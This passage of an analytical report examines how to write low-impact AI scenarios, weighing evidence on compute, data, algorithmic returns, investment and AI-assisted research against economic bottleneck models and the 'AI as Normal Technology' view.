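In the ending called A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly better. AI shares plunge and many start-ups close or turn to consulting. But tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants, research tools and digital companions, and doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses. Investors cautiously return in 2028, and by 2029 AI is one tool among many.

In Decentralised Mayhem, the bet succeeds. Four months later a rival releases an open-weight model that is about as good, and in December 2027 a research collective breaks its safeguards. Hackers use the uncensored copies to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models, but those already online can't be recalled. Small firms pay AI companies for protection.

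Only A Bright Winter is a low-impact scenario. Decentralised Mayhem begins when the plateau ends and causes severe damage, so a planner who takes "Plateau" from the list of titles as the low-impact case should specify the ending. A Bright Winter also comes close to the combination that the team had struck out, since open models, mostly older or smaller ones, keep prices low and no catastrophe follows. The Centre notes that its final scenarios moved beyond the initial selection as experts commented on drafts, so a future excluded by the grid can be added back during drafting.

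### A story told season by season

The Centre used its grid to choose the scenarios and then wrote each one year by year. Other writers skip the grid. They start from the present, decide what happens next and continue from there, turning their view of current trends into a single timeline.

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote *A Medium Scenario* in response to *AI 2027*'s call for alternative timelines. They call a future "low" if new AI has little effect, "high" if superintelligence decides humanity's fate, and "medium" if the effects are large but superintelligence never arrives. They thought a medium or high future was nearly certain within five to ten years, so they ruled out a low one before the story began.

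The scenario runs from summer 2025 to autumn 2029, with a final look at 2035. AI becomes reliable and learns to work on long tasks, but its general intelligence plateaus just short of the most able people. In spring 2027, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, but the models are capable enough for most jobs. Reported US unemployment reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27, 10% a year later and 25% by the end of 2029, while the economy grows by 20% a year. The government pays every adult $1,000 a month, and most people spend their free time on a social network filled with AI-generated videos and artificial friends.

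Such a story is easy to check because its events have dates. In this one, hiring for knowledge work has fallen by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026. The story's ceiling on intelligence already looks doubtful. Most leading models in its winter of 2026–27 are slightly less intelligent than an ordinary smart person, which is hard to reconcile with AI's results in mathematics.

Writers who put dates in a scenario also have to explain delays, whereas they can enter "low adoption" in a grid without explaining it. If they claim that AI could do a bookkeeper's job in 2026 and that bookkeepers are still working in 2030, they have to explain what kept bookkeepers employed in each year in between.

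Writing a scenario as a story makes its assumptions look like events. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues describe developers discovering that very intelligent AI is hard to build, but their whole story depends on assuming this. Slow procurement and cautious managers also make dull reading, so a writer may be tempted to add a crash or a wave of hacking that the low-impact case does not require.

### Following one future through each method

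Suppose that by 2032 AI does most office work well and firms use it heavily, but output hardly grows because planning approvals, construction and clinical trials take as long as ever. A grid of capability and adoption would put this future in the same quadrant as an economic boom, which is the more obvious scenario to write.

The UK's six uncertainties do not include output, so the writers decide on growth afterwards. Productivity rises substantially in all three scenarios with stronger AI. Growth still suffers in one of these, Transformation Economy, because displaced workers spend less. The Centre's nine questions do not cover use or output, so the bottleneck future and the boom would have identical answers.

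Someone writing a dated story could easily include the bottlenecks, but only if they thought of them, and nothing in the method would prompt them to. However, any grid with a capability axis automatically raises the possibility of a plateau, provided the low end of the axis is low enough. A storyteller who expects rapid progress may never consider that possibility.

It therefore makes sense to combine the methods. Before the planners fix their axes, someone who expects little from AI could write a two-page story with dated events, and the planners could check that their grid has a place for each obstacle to AI in the story. They should also list every combination they strike out and mark it as contradictory, implausible or irrelevant to their question, so that a later user with a different question can restore the irrelevant ones.

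## Conditions under which AI would stop improving

AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and more data, because researchers find better algorithms and, increasingly, because AI does part of the research. If one of these slows down, the others can make up some or all of the loss. The writer of a plateau scenario based on a shortage of, for example, electricity or text therefore has to assume a large shortage and explain why nothing offsets it.

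### How the growth rates combine

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute". In a 2025 pilot survey, METR defined its growth between two models as how many times the older model's compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

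Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The table below uses the lower end and, for illustration, assumes that better algorithms triple the value of each unit of compute every year.

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Doublings a year |
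|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 4x | 3x | 12x | 3.6 |
| Compute growth slows | 2x | 3x | 6x | 2.6 |
| Compute stops growing | 1x | 3x | 3x | 1.6 |
| Compute stops growing, AI doubles the speed of algorithmic work | 1x | 9x | 9x | 3.2 |
| Both weaken sharply | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 0.6 |

If compute stops growing but AI doubles the speed of algorithmic work, each year brings two years' worth of algorithmic gains, and overall progress stays near the trend. Progress nearly stops only when compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow.

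These rates can be related to a plateau, defined as a time horizon that doubles at most once in three years. On the older trend, horizons doubled every seven months, or 1.7 times a year. If effective compute doubled 3.6 times a year over the same period, each doubling of the horizon took about 2.1 doublings of effective compute. A plateau would then require effective compute to grow by no more than about 1.6x a year. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. On that trend, with the same growth in effective compute, the limit would be about 1.3x a year.

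This calculation assumes that each doubling of effective compute will continue to add the same amount of ability, which may not hold. Hobbs and colleagues point out that "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, are regularities in past data and don't guarantee that further scaling will bring useful gains. If each doubling added less, ability could start to plateau while compute was still growing quickly.

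### Power, chips and construction times

Compute is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading developers have expanded their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock was growing about threefold. At those rates, two companies starting with a 20% share would double it in two and a half years and hold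 about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. This slowdown, around 2030, is probably the most predictable in any of the inputs.

Electricity looks like a weaker limit on AI progress than people often suppose. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. But OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of more than 9 planned for 2029.

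Larger data centres take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI estimates one to three years for a very large data centre and four to five for Meta's Hyperion, which should open in late 2029 or 2030. Developers therefore have to commit money earlier for each further increase in scale, when they know less about what it will bring. Local votes against data centres can add to the delay, because a developer who loses one needs another site with a large grid connection and permits, and such sites are scarce.

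Developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer short of chips may divert some from training to avoid losing customers. That would slow development of the next model, although the extra revenue would help to buy more chips later.

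None of these limits alone would stop compute from growing. Even a year's delay at every new site would only postpone the growth by a year. Stopping it would take something more drastic, such as a long interruption in the supply of chips.

### Data and checkable tasks

The amount of data used to train leading models has grown about 2.6x a year since 2010, according to Hobbs and colleagues, and people do not write new text anywhere near that fast. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that text may already be running short for the compute available in 2026 and will probably be far too scarce for the compute available in 2028–2030.

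Developers have responded by training models through trial and error on tasks where software can check the result. This method needs much less human text. It used little compute at first, so it could grow very quickly, but once it uses a large part of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Hobbs and colleagues expected it to approach that point by 2026. The method also works best where somebody has defined success precisely.

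AI models have improved quickly on tasks where success is well defined. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

In another experiment, Anthropic had AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written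 the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The evidence on work without a clear score is mixed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None reached the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But models' judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. The best model made a better suggestion than the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The test favours the models, since it includes only moments when a human went wrong and another Claude model did the judging, so the increase is more informative than either percentage.

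A plateau caused by a lack of data would therefore probably be uneven, like the OECD's "AI as a Narrow Tool" scenario, with AI stalling mainly at deciding what is worth doing.

### Falling returns to algorithmic work

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones tend to take more work. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 50% more research than the one before, and that the latest took eight months. If research effort stays constant, the next doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. To keep each doubling to eight months, research effort has to grow by about 84% a year.

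Research effort here includes compute as well as people, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Compute is tripling every year, and Kwa (2026) calculates that this alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. In the example above, researchers' output would then have to grow by only 23% a year to keep progress steady. If compute stopped growing, their output would have to triple every year.

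A freeze in compute would therefore slow progress more than the first table implies, because the search for better algorithms also needs compute. However, the 50% figure is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. A writer who relies on falling returns should state how fast they fall.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this, and it has an obvious commercial interest in them. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat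 lower.

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Led" means Claude did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic identified 542 kinds of task from about 15,000 examples, and Claude models rated how far AI had taken over each one.

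More code does not necessarily mean more research. Kwa calculates that eight times the code implies about 2.8 times the output if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The result is nearly the same if coding and other work are poor substitutes for each other. However, AI may write longer code for the same purpose. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, as an earlier experiment roughly suggests, a more cautious version of the calculation gives only 1.8 to 2.1 times the output. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues disagree. In Greenblatt's formula, a value of 2.5 makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast.

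METR also studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it.

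A plateau scenario has to overcome this kind of offset, but the evidence has weaknesses. Different analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Many of the tests are close to their maximum scores. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

In a 2025 survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave this threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters raised their median estimate to 18% when assuming that AI outperformed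 humans at month-long research projects, while the experts stayed at about 20%.

The survey had only 18 participants, so its results are uncertain. METR's estimate for Anthropic does not settle the question either, because it measures one company's test scores over a shorter period. The survey also offers little support for a plateau, since participants who doubt a threefold acceleration may still expect progress to continue at its old pace.

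### The investment loop

Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. Investors can pay for the compute before the revenue arrives, but only while they expect the revenue to come.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Growth may have begun to slow, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

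Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, while the whole market for generative AI was worth less than $200 billion a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data centre earns money for years after it is built and many of the chips do other work, such as choosing advertisements. But according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the five largest spenders were on course, from the third quarter of 2026, to spend more than their businesses brought in. Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

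Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Most of the money goes to separate companies that buy the chips or build the data centres and repay the loans from rent. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back and that ranked behind the rest for repayment.

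Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for 2027. But the loan guarantees from Broadcom and Google have a weak point, because both companies sell AI chips. A collapse in demand would hurt their business just as lenders called on them to pay.

To gauge how far investment would have to fall for AI to stop improving, the table below estimates the growth of the world's stock of AI compute under four paths for spending. It starts from Epoch AI's figures: chips equivalent to 20 million of Nvidia's H100s sold by the end of 2025, a stock that had tripled during that year, and sales growing 2.5x in 2026. The calculation assumes that each dollar buys 30% more compute every year and that nobody retires old chips.

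| Spending from 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Growth in 2029 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 2.4x | 2.3x | 2.2x | 12x |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.5x | 4.2x |
| Halves and stays there | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 2.6x |
| Falls by 80% and stays there | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.6x |

Growth in compute slows even if spending never falls. If spending grows 70% a year, about its recent rate among the largest cloud companies, the world's stock of compute grows less than 2.5x a year. The leading developers' compute can grow faster than that only while their share of the world's stock keeps rising.

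Stopping progress is much harder. If spending halved for three years, compute would still grow about 1.4x a year, so algorithms could improve by no more than about 1.2x a year to keep effective compute growth under the 1.6x limit. Even if spending fell by 80%, algorithms could improve by only about 1.4x a year. The leading developers' share of the world's chips also could not grow. If two of them doubled their share while spending was halved, their compute would grow about 1.7x a year, which is above the limit even without any improvement in algorithms.

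A short crash in spending would not be enough to stop AI from improving. If spending halved in 2027 and returned to its 2026 level in 2028, compute would grow 1.4x in the first year and about 1.75x in the second. Data centres already under construction would probably soften the slowdown further. According to the forum comment on scaling laws, which reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, a burst bubble might leave the models of 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. If compute grows about threefold a year, that is a delay of one year.

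The loop can also run in reverse, but slowly. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, because many potential users have not yet adopted them. They think AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion and capabilities then froze in August 2027. Revenue of that size would pay for a great deal of research into ending the plateau. Because investors have paid for growth, however, they might lose confidence much sooner than customers.

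### The case for a coming plateau

Low-impact scenarios limit how much can be spent on AI. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. AI cannot earn that much and have little effect, so in any low-impact scenario growth in its revenue, and then in compute, has to slow. Costs also limit growth. According to Epoch AI, once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030.

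Other limits take effect at about the same time. Training text runs short, the compute used to train on checkable tasks can no longer grow faster than total compute, and the largest data centres take four or five years to build. As compute grows more slowly, researchers can't increase their experiments fast enough to make up for falling returns. AI helps mostly with work that already has a clear goal, and people still have to choose the goals. Anthropic describes a similar future, which it considers unlikely, where more compute and data don't give AI the judgement of a great researcher and further progress requires a new idea.

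This is a good argument for a slowdown around 2029 or 2030, but a plateau would require several inputs to weaken severely in the same years, which is more believable if they share a cause. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. An international agreement to stop training larger models would be especially effective, since it could restrict both compute and research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowing of AI development. A writer could reasonably base a plateau on such an agreement, but the scenario would be political, and a new government could reverse the agreement.

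### The case against

None of the main measures of progress had flattened by December 2026. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of published research, rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. In mathematics, AI has gone from solving competition problems to solving well-known open problems, and mathematicians now use it widely. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

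The money for the next round is also largely in place. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 was almost $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A plateau beginning in 2027 would therefore require a sudden shock. Epoch AI does not expect a "wall" in 2029 either, because flat spending would still buy more chips, the chips would still improve, and researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

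For the next year or two, the case against a plateau is much stronger than the case for one. It weakens after that because most of the evidence comes from a period of rapid growth in compute and provides little information about how well AI-assisted research would do without that growth.

### Older arguments that no longer hold

Some experts argued that AI worked mainly by memorising its training data and filling in the gaps between examples, which would limit what it could do. Hobbs and colleagues described this view as disputed in early 2026. It is now hard to defend for mathematics, since the training data could not have contained the solution to an open problem. It could still be true in fields without checkable answers.

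Sceptics could also cite METR's experiment in early 2025, in which experienced open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had in fact made them about 20% slower. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that later models do speed programmers up. But the experiment still shows that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to distrust the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

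Another argument was that customers would never pay enough to cover the cost of better models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. By the end of July 2026, its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Customers clearly do pay, but it is still unknown whether they will pay enough to justify a trillion dollars of investment a year.

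The expected shortage of text has not stopped progress so far, because developers found they could also train models on tasks whose answers can be checked. Someone who predicts a plateau from lack of data now has to argue that these tasks will run out too, or that skill at them won't carry over to other work.

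## Conditions under which capable AI would change little

If AI keeps improving, the writer of a low-impact scenario has to explain why better systems add so little to economic output. AI may take over only a small share of work, or it may take over much of it while the remaining work limits total output. Economists have simple formulas for both cases, so the writer can calculate how small AI's share has to be.

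### Multiplying tasks by savings

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it a quarter cheaper. The economy saves 0.5% of its costs and can use the freed labour and money elsewhere. Under Hulten's theorem, the total productivity gain from many small changes like this is roughly the share of costs affected times the average saving.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

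Both inputs reflect the AI of 2023, and other economists have challenged them. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that each year of progress in the best models cut the time per task by 8%. The paper projects that AI will make workers 175% more productive on the tasks it affects. Multiplying this by the full 19.9% of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's 57% share of costs gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

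That result is probably too high. It assumes that firms will automate every exposed task, even when doing so is unprofitable. It also uses the increase in productivity where Acemoglu used the cost saving, and the two differ greatly when the change is large. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes a task in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost. With that saving, the same formula gives about 7%.

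| Inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| All exposed tasks, same saving | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| All exposed tasks, 64% less labour | 19.9% | 36% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Half of all tasks, 64% less labour | 50% | 36% | 18% | 1.7% |

The last two rows leave out what firms pay for AI. The third row happens to match Aghion and Bunel's estimate. An extra 0.7% a year would disappoint an investor who expected an industrial revolution, but a finance ministry would welcome it as a large gain.

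The formula also omits some ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, objects that Acemoglu dismissed the most important ones, such as faster research, in a sentence. It argues that if more fields of research came to rely on heavy computation, that alone could double productivity growth. Acemoglu, by contrast, cautions that the gains could be smaller than the formula implies. Most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and he expects more complex tasks that depend on context to be harder to automate.

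### The bottleneck model

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. But if AI makes some tasks a thousand times faster, the result depends on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 there is no substitution, so a car factory with unlimited engines and no wheels produces no cars. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Between 0 and 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output.

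Let s be the share of costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over. Let A be the amount of work done on those tasks and R the amount done on the rest, both set to 1 at the start. With σ = 0.5, total output Y follows

1/Y = (1 − s)/R + s/A

If AI does half the work at unlimited speed, the last term disappears, 1/Y falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, output rises tenfold. Making half the tasks only ten times faster already raises output by 82%, so unlimited speed on those tasks adds little more.

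Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output could rise if some tasks became unlimitedly productive. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, output can grow by at most a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is those tasks' share of output. They call the tasks "weak links" and use σ = 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by at most 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at 0.3. They estimate that cognitive work a person could do remotely makes up about a third of output. Even if AI did all of it with unlimited productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

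These limits assume that the amount of work done on the other tasks stays the same. But if AI does half the work, the people who used to do it can move to the other half. If they all do, and are equally good at it, each remaining task gets twice as much labour and output doubles again, to four times its original level. The table shows both cases. For simplicity, its last two columns treat all costs as wages.

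| Share of costs AI takes over | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02x | 1.01x | 1.04x | 1.03x |
| One third | 1.5x | 1.2x | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| Half | 2x | 1.3x | 4x | 2.7x |
| 90% | 10x | 2.7x | 100x | 27x |

An accountant can't retrain as an electrician or a nurse in a few months, so a scenario for 2030 should stay closer to the middle columns. Workers would have more time to change occupations by 2045, so there is much less reason to ignore the last two columns in a scenario for that year.

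### How large the bottleneck has to be

"Low impact" here means that output ends up no more than 10% above what it would have been without further progress in AI. If AI does the tasks it takes over at unlimited speed, bottleneck tasks must make up at least 91% of the economy's costs at σ = 0.5, or 80% at σ = 0.3, for impact to stay low. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, these minimums rise to about 95% and 94%.

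A scenario in which AI takes over all remote work by 2030 fails this condition at either value of σ, even if nobody changes jobs. To meet it, the writer has to keep AI's share of the work small or its speed modest. For example, if AI doubled the speed of half of all cognitive work, output would rise by about 9% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.3. Most offices could therefore use AI heavily under this condition, as long as AI did not replace most of them.

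The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labour, which mostly put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ must be lower still. They also point out that chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this if abundant computing power could not make up for a shortage of other things. But all of this evidence comes from machines that needed people to operate them, and an AI system that can do most of what a person does may be a much better substitute.

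### What would shrink it

The bottleneck shrinks when machines start doing tasks that only people could do before. In the past, this has mattered more than speeding up tasks that machines already did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. However, they relied on ChatGPT to determine which tasks had been automated, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast as they recorded, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls to nearly zero.

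They then simulated the future under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at the historical rate for business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the tasks. A low-impact scenario therefore has to assume both that weak links exist and that AI resembles past automation in speed.

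Critics think even the fast case is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects to the structure of the model, in which new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also has no AI workers that firms could add by the million, and no way for AI to improve AI faster than it improves everything else. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

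The objection about aiming research at bottlenecks seems the strongest to me in principle, but how much it matters depends on the bottleneck.

Scarce tasks command high prices, so a firm that could automate house wiring would profit greatly, and many will try. But a firm can't profit from a faster alternative to a planning committee if the law requires the committee to meet. Other tasks stay human because customers want a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A scenario writer should therefore name each bottleneck and explain why robots, new laws or changing tastes would not remove it.

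Weak links that limit how much AI adds to output don't limit harm in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. AI that is excellent at software but mediocre elsewhere might add little to output and still help a criminal hack the financial system.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

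The best-known case that capable AI will change the economy slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and distinguished four stages: models gain new abilities, companies turn these into products, early users experiment with the products, and organisations restructure themselves around them. He argues that the last stage takes decades, as it did when factories adopted electricity, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

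Narayanan calls AI a "normal" technology, but he also describes it as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. In this report's terms, he expects transformative AI with a long delay. His view supports a low-impact scenario for 2030 but not for 2060.

Some critics object more to the name than to the argument. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would think too much like humans for "normal" to make sense. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks overstate usefulness and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

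Narayanan and Kapoor replied to several misreadings of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025. They answered the complaint that the view is almost a tautology by saying it is worth stating because believers in superintelligence hold the opposite view. Interest in their earlier essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but they thought anyone persuaded by that disappointment had probably misunderstood them. Their argument is about what happens after models become capable, so it does not depend on models stalling.

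In 2026 Narayanan qualified the framework, saying it holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that builds its own successors. Even then, he doubts that people would suddenly lose their jobs, because many limits lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, still needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. He also argued that AI lags far behind humans in creativity, but AI's results in mathematics make that argument less convincing.

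The main disagreement is over why people would keep the remaining work. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering a result for which someone is accountable. AI has shortened the execution stage. Programmers spend 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study, so if AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a programmer could get 1.1 to 2.6 times as much done.

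They argue that better models will not compress the other two parts, because once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can buy that decision and the valuable human choices move to a higher level. This may be true of competition between firms, but it does not show that total output stays low. If AI made most decisions, firms could produce far more even while people argued over the few that remained. They also write that teams must check AI's work because today's AI is so unreliable, but better models could remove that reason. Their argument that societies can choose to keep people accountable is more durable, though a scenario based on it depends on laws and customs, which can change.

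### What holds back adoption

Liability makes someone pay for AI's mistakes. A hospital that would lose a lawsuit over a missed tumour has a reason to keep a doctor checking every scan, and the doctor's time then limits how many scans the hospital can process. If checking takes a third as long as the original work, output per doctor can at most triple, however fast the AI is. Insurers could loosen this limit once they had enough data to price AI's errors, because a hospital could then pay a premium instead of having a doctor check every scan. The scenario should therefore state who bears the loss when AI fails and why nobody will insure against it.

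Regulation can forbid a use of AI or require a human signature. These rules apply even if AI is reliable and cheap, so they are a good explanation for low use of very capable systems. But they cover only some of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor note that software engineering has very few regulatory barriers and infer that most other professions are better protected. Regulation can also end abruptly, for instance if a government with a shortage of doctors lets AI prescribe common drugs.

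Reorganisation takes longer because no single person can order it. A firm has to retrain staff, redraw responsibilities and often replace old systems before AI saves it much. New firms can avoid most of this by building around AI from the start, so the delay depends partly on how quickly they can take customers from old ones. Winning those customers is easier in online retail than in hospitals or electricity supply. A writer who expects reorganisation to take until 2040 should explain what stops new firms from displacing old ones sooner.

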